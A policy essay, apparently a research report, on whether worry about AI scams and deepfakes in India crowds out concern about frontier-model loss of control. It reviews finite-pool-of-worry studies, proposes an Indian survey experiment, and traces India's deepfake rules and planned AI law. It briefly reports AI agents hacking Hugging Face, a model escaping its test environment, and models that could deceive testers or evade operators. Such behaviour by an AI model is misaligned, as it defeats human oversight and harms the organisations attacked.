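| Hacking or weapon-making with AI's help | Security updates, policing, control of materials | Testing before release, incident reports, halts | Yes |
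| Loss of control | Security updates at the organisations an AI system attacks | Tests for deception, incident reports, halts | Yes, and little else would |

The case of the man in Kolkata shows why tackling fraud depends so much on the first set of remedies. A phone company that checked callers might have flagged the number. If his bank had held transfers to new recipients for a few hours, he would have had time to ring the real Ajoy, which he did only after paying. A refund would have made up his loss. Labels and takedowns would not have helped, because nobody had posted anything.

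A rule requiring makers of voice generators to confirm a person's consent before the software copies their voice might also have helped. It would stop a fraudster from using a law-abiding product, but he could look for another one. Testing frontier models would have helped only if his software came from a frontier developer, and a voice cloner needs far less computation than a frontier model.

### Where the remedies meet

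The two sets of remedies overlap most in testing for misuse. A red-teamer can ask a model for instructions to make a weapon, and then ask it to imitate a bank manager or undress a woman in a photograph. Where a law already requires developers to test for the gravest misuse, lawmakers could add fraud and sexual images to the list with little extra work for developers. People worried about those harms would then have a direct interest in the law. After polling young Indians, Childlight (2026) called for developers to build safety into AI from the start, with oversight and careful thought about misuse.

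Safety testing before release matters especially for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies or switch on a filter afterward. Decode and Tattle found that Alibaba models of this kind had been used to make fake sexual images in India. Testers would also have to check how easily someone could retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

A law that covers only frontier models may miss the ones that fraudsters use. South Korea's duties for frontier models apply only above a computing threshold, and a model that generates fake nudes can fall far below it. Legislators could require tests against impersonation for models of any size, but they would then be regulating many small companies and would need a different kind of inspector.

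Marking AI output also involves both developers and platforms. A developer can build a hidden signal into a picture or recording as the model produces it, and a platform can detect that signal and add a visible label. Platforms can't label reliably unless developers add the signal. But fraudsters can choose generators that leave no mark, and people who run a model on their own computers may be able to switch the marking off. On a telephone call, the signal would have to survive the phone line, and someone would have to check for it before the victim paid. Marking also doesn't help with the most serious kinds of misuse, such as producing a recipe for a chemical weapon, which is just as dangerous with a label.

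Makers of voice and video generators could have further duties, such as keeping customer records. In the Assam case, such records from the services that generated the images might have helped police as much as Meta's data did. A government that enforces these duties would employ people who know how to question AI companies and inspect their records. Their office could later oversee frontier developers, although judging whether a model deceives its testers takes different expertise from judging whether a company asked for consent.

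Incident reporting could also link general regulation to oversight of frontier models. Adding a question about AI to India's cybercrime complaint form would begin to show how often criminals use it, and complaints that mention the same generator could go to its maker. Frontier rules such as New York's require developers to report incidents. A regulator that received both kinds of report could notice when a new kind of fraud followed the release of a new model.

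### The gap at loss of control

The overlap nearly disappears for loss of control. A model that began to evade its operators would leave no video to take down, payment to reverse or fraudster to arrest, and the first signs would probably appear inside the company that trained it. Outsiders would learn of them only if inspectors had access, the company reported them or an employee spoke out.

Cybersecurity is the closest thing to a shared remedy. For an organisation, a break-in by an AI agent, like the one at Hugging Face, resembles an ordinary hack, and the same security updates help against both. Public anger about hacking could therefore support rules on agents. But fixing the vulnerability in the victim's system does not change the agent, and only the developer can retrain it or shut it down.

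Halting training is the remedy furthest from everyday experience, because it has to happen before anyone is harmed. It is also the remedy that governments outside the United States and China are least able to use alone. India's rules can make a platform remove an image, but the Indian government can't order a laboratory in California to stop a training run. It could keep the finished model out of the Indian market, or join other governments in an agreement that binds the laboratory. Pollsters have asked Indians about international agreements on AI in general, but seemingly never about either of these options.

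## Whether one worry displaces another

The claim that worry about scams crowds out worry about frontier models rests on the assumption that public attention is fixed, so more concern about one danger means less about others. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly on climate change, and two political scientists have tested part of it on AI.

### The argument and its mirror image

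Critics of catastrophic-risk research hold that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today, according to *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) makes the same complaint, that public debate over whether a future system might escape control pushes aside questions about who owns data, who holds power and who profits. The complaint also comes from outside the West. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, argues against two 2025 predictions that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

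Ethicists who make this argument often add that technology executives have a conflict of interest. Executives have led much of the public debate about extinction, which may suit them better than a debate about the products they sell now. Some of these ethicists would keep extinction on the agenda but weigh it against other threats to humanity, AI's potential benefits and the fair sharing of its burdens.

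The argument depends on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one at a time. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment led to more worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, present harms would not necessarily get less attention. Executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well be a distraction, but they might behave that way even if nobody discussed extinction.

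Some advocates of frontier-model oversight make the opposite complaint, that present harms draw attention away from loss of control. Scams and deepfakes harm new people every week, and a developer can often address a particular complaint with a filter. Officials who handle visible faults one at a time may approve each new model because it lacks the faults of the last. These advocates also say that opponents pick the weakest item from a long list of risks and use it to dismiss the rest. In the United States, they add, arguments over bias have made some politicians hostile to the word "safety", so people who want to discuss loss of control struggle to get a hearing.

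Others think worries about AI reinforce each other. People who learn that a technology is dangerous in a new way have no obvious reason to think its other dangers are smaller, especially when the same companies are involved. Even if attention is limited, people could make time for a new worry about AI by thinking less about immigration or sport rather than less about other AI harms.

### Fourteen farmers and a dry spring

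The psychological basis for crowding out is the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can only worry so much, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues trace the idea to a 1997 chapter on perceptions of climate change by the psychologist Elke Weber. Weber and two co-authors credit earlier work by Linville, from 1991.

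In an early field test in the Argentine Pampas, Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004, *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*) gave 14 farmers a description of a typical local farm and asked them to decide what to plant. The farmers then repeated the exercise with one change, a forecast of a very dry spring. Both times they rated four worries from 0 to 10.

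| Worry | Without the forecast | With the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Politics and taxes | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Price of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Price of crops at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |

Worry about politics fell although the political situation in the exercise had not changed, and Hansen and colleagues took this as some evidence for a finite pool of worry. The support in their table is weak. The drop in political worry was significant only at the 10% level, and worry about input prices rose more than worry about the weather. The four ratings total 28.9 without the forecast and 31.3 with it, but a fixed pool would have kept the total the same. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47, but with 14 people a correlation has to reach about 0.53 in size to be significant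 at the 5% level.

The same project also tested for "single-action bias", in which a person who has taken one step against a danger feels relieved and neglects other useful steps. Hansen and colleagues found no sign of it in the planting exercise. In real life, however, farmers who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate or to have bought crop insurance. This is only a hint of the bias, because storage may make insurance less necessary. But if voters behave the same way, passing a rule on deepfakes could reduce demand for further AI rules, even if nobody's opinion of frontier models changed.

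In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, Weber (2006) concluded that campaigners should raise concern about global warming carefully so as not to lower concern about other risks. Weber also thought that worry might be necessary but not sufficient for people to protect themselves.

### A pandemic and a war

The Covid-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because it gave whole countries a new and urgent worry within weeks. Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, and 33% thought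 the reverse.

People did change what they talked about. Between March 2019 and February 2020, 0.145% of the British tweets that Evensen and colleagues collected contained the word "climate". Over the next six months the share fell by more than half, to 0.064%.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China, using surveys, news coverage and Twitter. As worry about Covid-19 and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber, whose work had popularized the finite pool of worry, was one of the researchers. The study is some of the best evidence from outside the West, although climate change was already familiar in all three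 countries and loss of control over AI is not familiar in most countries.

*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) found that Ukrainians whose lives the war had changed most were also more worried about extreme weather linked to climate change. It analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 randomly selected Ukrainians from autumn 2023. About 56% of those who said the war had changed their lives completely were highly worried about such weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. After allowing for age, sex and region, the most affected people had 2.35 times the odds of being highly worried rather than little worried. The paper suggests that a severe shock makes people more alert to other dangers. But the survey took place only once, so anxious people may have given high answers to both questions regardless of the war.

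Other studies do show displacement. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite research in Japan, where the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident raised some worries as others fell. They also cite an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which mentioning Covid-19 or Russian aggression lowered support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone, among Europeans whom neither crisis had affected directly. Worry can therefore hold steady while support for a policy drops, so an experiment on AI should measure both.

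All these studies compare climate change with a different kind of threat. Voice cloning and uncontrollable AI agents have more in common, so worry should spread between them more easily than between a virus and climate change. But they are also easier to confuse, and people may think that a rule against one has dealt with the other.

### Ten thousand readers of headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the better-known version of the argument directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. All 10,800 participants were recruited through Prolific, and none took part more than once. The samples were balanced for sex and political ideology.

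Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about harms that AI causes now, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences between newspapers would not affect the answers.

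Participants then judged three kinds of outcome: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job loss, and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was to cause each outcome or be able to. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

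The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average answer. The researchers registered 69 predictions in advance, so three or four would have passed the 5% threshold by chance alone (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The adjusted p-values account for this, and those below 0.05 count as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
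| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't lower their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, and in Study 1 it raised them. Whatever they had read, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

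The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just missed significance after the adjustment. People who had read about extinction thought that bias or misinformation would matter somewhat less, perhaps because these harms seem smaller next to extinction. The drop did not recur in Study 3, where the published p-value implies a plausible range for the change of about −0.18 to +0.40. A drop as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely for Americans, but a small one is possible. If the two studies were about equally precise, their average is a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could still be chance.

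Hoes's conclusion is more cautious than the title of the University of Zurich article, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. She says that talking about long-term risks doesn't necessarily make people less alert to present ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, welcomed the study and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

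### What the headlines leave open

This result shows that warnings about extinction did little or nothing to reduce concern about present harms. Supporters of frontier-model oversight sometimes cite it as proof that the two kinds of worry coexist, but they need to know whether a story about a phone scam lowers concern about loss of control. The result doesn't settle that, because people who read about extinction still have daily reminders of false information and job losses, while people who read about a scam may have no other reason to think about loss of control that day.

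Hoes and Gilardi have already collected some of the evidence. One group in their Study 3 read only headlines about immediate harms, and participants also rated existential risks. The article charts every group's ratings but gives effect sizes only for the extinction headlines. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the effect of the immediate-harm headlines on Americans' and Britons' ratings of existential risk. Those headlines covered harms to society as a whole, however, and a story about an old man who has lost his savings might have a different effect.

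The rating scales are another limit. A person can give every danger ten out of ten, so ratings can detect a finite pool of worry but are poorly suited to detecting a finite pool of attention, which is what Sisco and colleagues found evidence for. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, to support a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, to give their views on AI policy. These questions come closer to what a politician would want to know, but their short article doesn't report the results.

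The participants also answered in the same session in which they read the headlines, and they were not surveyed again a month later. People can hear and talk about a deepfake scandal for weeks, so reading five headlines may be too little exposure to displace another worry. An effect that appears within minutes may also be gone by the next day.

The dispute is also about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to official agendas, research money and regulators' time. A newspaper's front page has limited space, and a ministry may have five people who understand AI. Critics of extinction talk point to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophic risk and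 one with democracy and fairness. Britain said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms.

Events elsewhere in 2023 fit the distraction argument badly. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with fraud, bias, privacy and job losses as well as the most capable models. That August, months after the open letter calling for a pause, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the extinction debate. It also comes entirely from rich countries with large ministries and wealthy foundations, and a small government has less capacity to work on both sets of problems at once.

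### A Chinese experiment on visible and invisible risks

Researchers outside the West have run experiments with similar materials, but to answer other questions. In April 2026, researchers showed 635 Chinese adults from an online panel a mock post from Weibo, a Chinese social network, describing a risk of AI for 40 seconds (data in Zhang, 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). They randomly varied whether the risk was visible or invisible, and whether the post came from an AI, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science commentator.

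Each of the 12 combinations had about 53 people. The researchers measured trust in AI and in science before and after the post. They also asked participants how credible the post was and how much they feared AI.

The division into visible and invisible risks resembles the difference between a fake video, which anyone can watch, and a model that deceives its testers. The experiment could therefore show whether people fear AI more after reading about one kind of risk than the other, and whether that depends on who is speaking. But because it measured fear of AI as a whole, it can't show whether one worry displaces another. A reader who became more afraid of fraud and less afraid of loss of control might end up with the same score. To detect displacement, the researchers would have had to ask about each danger separately.

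### Stories that lead from one harm to another

Campaigners who want rules on powerful AI have run their own tests, and they increasingly start with everyday harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children moved people most, while those about existential risk moved them least. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 points out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

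These tests show which danger mobilises people best, but not whether people mobilised by a threat to their jobs then care more about loss of control or forget about it. A campaign could recruit thousands of supporters by warning about job losses, only for them to lose interest when it turns to testing frontier models.

In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, the firm Engagious (2026) tried to combine different worries about AI in one story. In July and August 2026 it ran American focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to register their reactions to messages. The most successful story began with current problems, including jobs, harm to children and privacy, then moved on to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Engagious reports that this case for safety guardrails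 worked with men and women of both ideologies.

This is what one would expect if worries reinforce each other, but the groups were small and heard the whole story. Without a comparison group that heard only the section on catastrophe, it is impossible to tell whether opening with jobs helped. An Indian version might begin with a cloned voice and would need the same comparison.

### An experiment for India

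An experiment in India could settle more of this question than another American one. Fear of fraud is widespread in India, and fear of uncontrollable AI, which supposedly competes with it, is less familiar. Interviewers would visit randomly chosen households, as Pew's do. Each person would listen to a two-minute news report in their own language, so that reading ability would not matter.

Chance would assign one of four reports:

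- the Kolkata man who sent money to a caller with a cloned voice;
- the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face;
- both stories, with a sentence explaining that rules on AI developers could cover both;
- an unrelated story, such as one about the monsoon.

Afterwards, a random half of all respondents would also hear that the government already requires platforms to remove fake intimate images within two hours. Comparing the two halves' support for other AI rules would test for single-action bias, in which solving one problem reduces demand for solving others. Lower support in the half told about the takedown rule would be evidence of this bias.

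Three kinds of question would follow. People would first rate their worry about each danger from 1 to 10, as in the work of Hoes and Gilardi. They would then divide ten tokens among AI scams, fake images, job losses from AI, AI that people cannot control, hospitals, water supply and ordinary crime, to show where they wanted the government to put its effort. The list includes hospitals and water because AI may draw attention away from subjects unrelated to it. Physical tokens would make the task easier for people with little schooling.

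The budget matters because choosing and rating give different results, even among experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 specialists ranked overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it eighth of 24 risks when each picked the three that worried them most, but twentieth when they rated severity. Part of the gap arose because they rated severity only for risks in their own field, while they could pick from the whole list. All the Indian respondents should therefore do both tasks.

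Last, the interviewers would ask how strongly people support three specific rules, using Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-point scale. One would make banks hold large transfers to new recipients for a few hours, another would make developers of the most capable models let outside experts test those models before release, and the third would let India keep an untested model off its market. The interviewers could also use Lundgren and Tallberg's question about whether people expect AI to affect them personally, and ask it before the story so that the story can't influence the answer.

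The experiment would need about 6,300 people, well above Pew's 2025 sample in India. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in support for a rule, each of the four groups needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people. If interviewers assign stories at random within each village, the similarity of neighbours should affect comparisons between groups much less than it affects a national average.

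The stories also have to make people more worried about scams. In March 2024 researchers told Americans that AI threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. People who heard that it was near were not significantly more alarmed, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Most Indians in the mobile operators' survey were already very worried about scams, so one more story may not worry them much more. If the stories don't raise worry about scams, the experiment can't test whether that worry displaces others, so a pilot should first check whether they do.

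### Reading the results

The most informative comparison is between people who heard about the Kolkata scam and those who heard about the monsoon. The table lists the main patterns that could appear in their answers about uncontrollable AI.

| Worry about uncontrollable AI | Tokens given to it | Support for testing frontier models | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises or holds | Rises | Worries reinforce each other |
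| Holds | Holds | Rises | People want developers supervised, whatever they think of loss of control |
| Holds | Falls | Holds | Attention moves but permission remains |
| Holds | Holds | Holds | People treat scams and frontier models as separate subjects |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Scams crowd out frontier models |

If only support for testing rose, the claim that near-term harms give governments a broad mandate would hold even if no one became afraid of catastrophe. If only the tokens fell, a government could still pass a frontier rule without much opposition, but few voters would press for one. That pattern would match what happened to climate change during the pandemic, and it and no change at all seem the most likely outcomes. Full crowding out seems least likely because worry itself has rarely fallen in the larger studies, though none of them tested a danger that a third of the public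 may never have heard of.

Comparing the group that heard both stories with the group that heard only about Hugging Face would show whether the scam story raises or lowers support for testing. If it raises support, a campaign could combine the two subjects. If it lowers support, advocates of frontier rules would do better to leave scams out of their speeches.

Interviewers should telephone everyone two weeks later, repeat the questions on rules and ask respondents which problem they had talked about most with family or friends. A difference that had vanished by then would matter little to a politician. Researchers would still learn nothing from the experiment about newsrooms or ministries, where attention is probably more limited. To study those, they could count news articles and parliamentary questions about powerful AI models in the months before and after a scandal such as the deepfake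 of Rashmika Mandanna.

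## Public worry and government policy in India and China

Government policy has roughly matched public worry in India, but not in China. Indians worry more about deepfakes than about uncontrollable AI, and their government has acted on deepfakes first, though some officials now talk about the most capable models too. The Chinese public is among the most optimistic about AI, yet its government has addressed loss of control.

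### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first in a series of international summits on AI, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. India and China were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit and focused more on investment and public benefit. India co-chaired it, then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

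*India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, says the summits included China, which the older Global Partnership on AI had left out. It also criticises the Global Partnership for having no way to hold members to account for the projects they agree on. The summits have the same weakness, since nobody can enforce their declarations.

In much of their coverage of the New Delhi summit, Western journalists said India had replaced safety with access and development, and left frontier risks behind. India's main replies come from Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. In the podcast episode *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) both reject the idea that India sidelined safety. According to the episode notes,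 more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with safety, trust and cross-border cooperation.

In the conversation itself, Ravindran gave the figure as a rough estimate and included sessions on access to AI, so a panel on bringing AI tools to rural schools might count towards the 60%. The figure doesn't contradict the critics, who complained that frontier risks got too little time, because a summit could spend most of its sessions on trust in the broad sense and hardly any on loss of control.

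Ravindran also thinks the change of emphasis was right. He argues that AI could bring better health care, education and government services to people who now lack them, so countries of the Global South should encourage its use and work out the safeguards as it spreads. He thinks "a 0.0001 percent existential risk" is the wrong place to start that conversation. His argument is strong if the risk is one in a million, but many of the specialists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction think it is far higher. Countries can also get the benefits without ignoring the risk, since a clinic can use a chatbot whose developer has had it tested.

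The summit's products support parts of both readings. Ravindran's group had members from governments and international organisations but none from companies. It planned a Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tests and good practice for places with few resources, but did not get enough money to develop its own tests. The group also wrote a guidance note on AI governance that 22 countries endorsed. The note lists issues a national policy should cover but prescribes nothing. Ravindran said this was because almost none of those countries would have supported a prescriptive note.

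Frontier companies made separate commitments to consider the Global South and to publish data on how people use their models. Ravindran called these commitments lightweight, and two companies declined to sign. He values the data because a government can't judge what AI will do to jobs without knowing who uses it and for what. The data therefore addresses a common worry about jobs, but a company could keep all these commitments without ever checking whether its model deceives its testers.

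By June, when the podcast came out, Ravindran was saying that frontier risks had changed in ways that would have seemed speculative a year earlier. He also worried that two countries held most of the strongest models.

### Indian replies to the calls for a slowdown

Those two concerns can support different policies, as the argument over slowing down showed in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reports that experts from Indian industry told the news agency PTI that India should not copy it. They wanted a framework that suited India's languages, its scale and an industry that mostly builds applications, and they named deepfakes and cyberattacks as risks to address. They disagreed about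 whether voluntary measures would be enough.

Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) pointed out that India is not yet pushing the AI frontier, so its more immediate concern is spreading the technology and managing the consequences. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to use the moment to shape AI safety through legislation and set an example for emerging economies. Policy Circle's *India could lead a third way in AI governance* argues that neither China's tight control nor America's reliance on the market suits India.

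The analysts are right about adoption, but this is a weaker objection to a slowdown than it first appears. A pause in training new models would leave existing ones in use, and Indian hospitals and banks have barely begun to use those. India would lose the better models that would have arrived a year or two later, but it might even gain, because its own developers would have time to catch up. The government has selected 20 proposals for Indian-made models, 12 of them large language models. The more serious objection is that a pause agreed between the US, China and a handful of companies could lock in the current ranking, even for countries that had no say in the agreement.

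### Deepfakes reach the statute book

India's rules on synthetic content look like the clearest case of public worry becoming law. After the deepfake of Rashmika Mandanna in late 2023, most people in one large online poll wanted platforms to remove such videos within a day. The IT ministry published draft rules in October 2025 and final rules on 10 February 2026, which took effect ten days later. Other pressures, including the scandal over Grok's images that January, may have sped up the final rules.

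The rules amend India's 2021 regulations on intermediaries, the companies that carry or host what other people post. They require labels and data on the origin of synthetic material, quicker handling of complaints, and removal of flagged unlawful content within three hours, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). The three-hour deadline applies only to requests from a court or an authorised official. The labelling duty applies both to intermediaries whose tools create synthetic content and to those that spread it, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), so it can cover an image generator as well as a social network.

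Some content is forbidden even with a label. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* lists the main kinds, including intimate images made without consent, false documents, material about explosives or arms, and false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. The draft would have required labels to cover a tenth of a picture or the first tenth of an audio clip, but the ministry replaced this with "clearly and prominently labelled".

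India's government then proposed tightening the wording again to require a label that stays visible for as long as the content is on screen, according to Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI-generated content under IT Rules*. The proposal would also require platforms to embed permanent identifiers that trace a file to the system that made it. These identifiers could help the police more than any visible label, because they point towards the company that holds the customer's records.

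### A law promised, then delayed

India's government moved much more slowly towards a general AI law. The IT ministry (MeitY) published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) in November, and one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". In December the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single law for all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

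Ministers changed their position within six months. On 11 June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told PTI that India needed a new AI law (Nadkarni 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for privacy professionals). In early July the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that existing laws had dealt with the first problems but that evolving risks might need a dedicated law (Kumar 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Days later he announced that drafting would begin.

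On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety, with deepfakes as a major theme, and to cover user harm, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and training for work, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and said industry must take primary responsibility for the risks. Two weeks later he said those risks had crossed a threshold that required legislation and promised the paper in the coming weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

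By 6 December the consultation paper was four weeks overdue. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Officials may be adding something about frontier models to a paper that began with deepfakes. The explanation may also be an excuse, since advanced models keep developing and the same reason could justify a delay at any time.

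Vaishnaw has not explained why the government changed its mind. Deepfakes were already an old problem by June, but one new factor was the hacking ability of frontier models. Early that month the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against frontier-AI cyber risks. On 5 June its deputy governor said that both the bank and a forum of several regulators were occupied with "Mythos-class" models. Anthropic had at first restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. Vaishnaw called for a new law six days after the deputy governor's briefing. The timing proves little, but it is consistent with the government listening to its regulators at least as much as to its voters.

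### What frontier developers have to do

The table shows who must do what under each Indian measure, and how much of the measure applies to companies that build frontier models.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who must act | What it asks of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance guidelines | Published November 2025, not binding | Nobody | Voluntary good practice |
| Summit commitments | Made February 2026, not binding | Companies that signed | Data on how people use their models |
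| Rules on synthetic content | In force since 20 February 2026 | Platforms and providers of generating tools | Labels, origin data and blocks, if they count as intermediaries |
| Central bank's order on AI cyber risk | Deadline passed 30 June 2026 | Banks and other regulated firms | Nothing directly |
| General AI law | Consultation paper delayed | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

None of these measures requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, report incidents to a regulator or stop a training run. The central bank's order is the only binding measure that mentions frontier AI, and it places its duties on those who could be harmed. That is a reasonable first step for a bank regulator.

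Even the rules on synthetic content may not reach every chatbot. When Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, asked whether generative AI services count as intermediaries, a junior minister replied that it depends on what the service does, as Nadkarni reported in August. Intermediaries that follow the rules get "safe harbour", protection from liability for what their users post. A company whose chatbot writes the answer has a weaker claim to that protection. If courts decide chatbots fall outside the category, their makers might face more liability for harmful answers but fewer of the duties placed on intermediaries.

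India has a body that could test models. The IndiaAI Safety Institute develops evaluation methods and risk assessments suited to India, but its role is research and it does not license models. The government also has some experience delaying a product's release. In the summer of 2026 the IT ministry asked WhatsApp to delay its optional usernames in India, because criminals might use them for impersonation and digital arrest scams, and gave the company three days to explain why it should not face action. Nadkarni notes that this raised the question of whether officials were using the safe harbour rules to approve products before launch.

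This is some of the best evidence that fear of impersonation can lead a government towards review before release. Officials intervened against a powerful foreign company before any Indian had lost money through the feature. But they were judging a messaging feature, whose dangers are easy for a police officer to imagine. To judge a frontier model, they would need access to it, people able to test it, and a legal basis that doesn't depend on how the company treats its users' posts.

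### When the state is the source of harm

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington research group that monitors hatred against minorities, objects to seeing the government as the public's protector. In a report on surveillance and minorities in India, it is concerned that the Indian state itself uses AI in ways that harm people, and that talk of safety aimed at companies overlooks this. If a police camera wrongly matches someone to a suspect, that person has to complain to the police. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of a faulty database match may not even learn that software was involved.

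Frontier-model oversight would do little about either case, because face recognition and database matching don't need a frontier model. A law that put duties only on AI companies wouldn't address these cases either. The remedies are limits on what officials may do, a duty to tell people when software has decided something about them, and a court or commission that can overrule the department. Vaishnaw's list of subjects for the consultation paper didn't include the government's own use of AI, though "user harm" could be stretched to cover it.

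The rules on deepfakes add to the critics' case because they strengthen the state's power to have content removed. Nadkarni reported that in the spring the Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, demanded the "unconditional withdrawal" of proposed changes to the intermediary rules. The Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital-rights group, warned of censorship. An official could call a satirical video of a minister a false depiction likely to deceive. Three hours leaves a platform little time to contest such an order, and the risk of losing its protection gives it a strong incentive to delete the video first.

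Courts have used similar powers well. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove AI-made material that falsely linked a cabinet minister and his family to wrongdoing over a fuel programme, and asked why ordinary victims should have to go to court. A minister can hire lawyers, but the woman with the loan app had only a helpline to call. A quick procedure would have helped her, but a government could also use it to remove a cartoon it dislikes.

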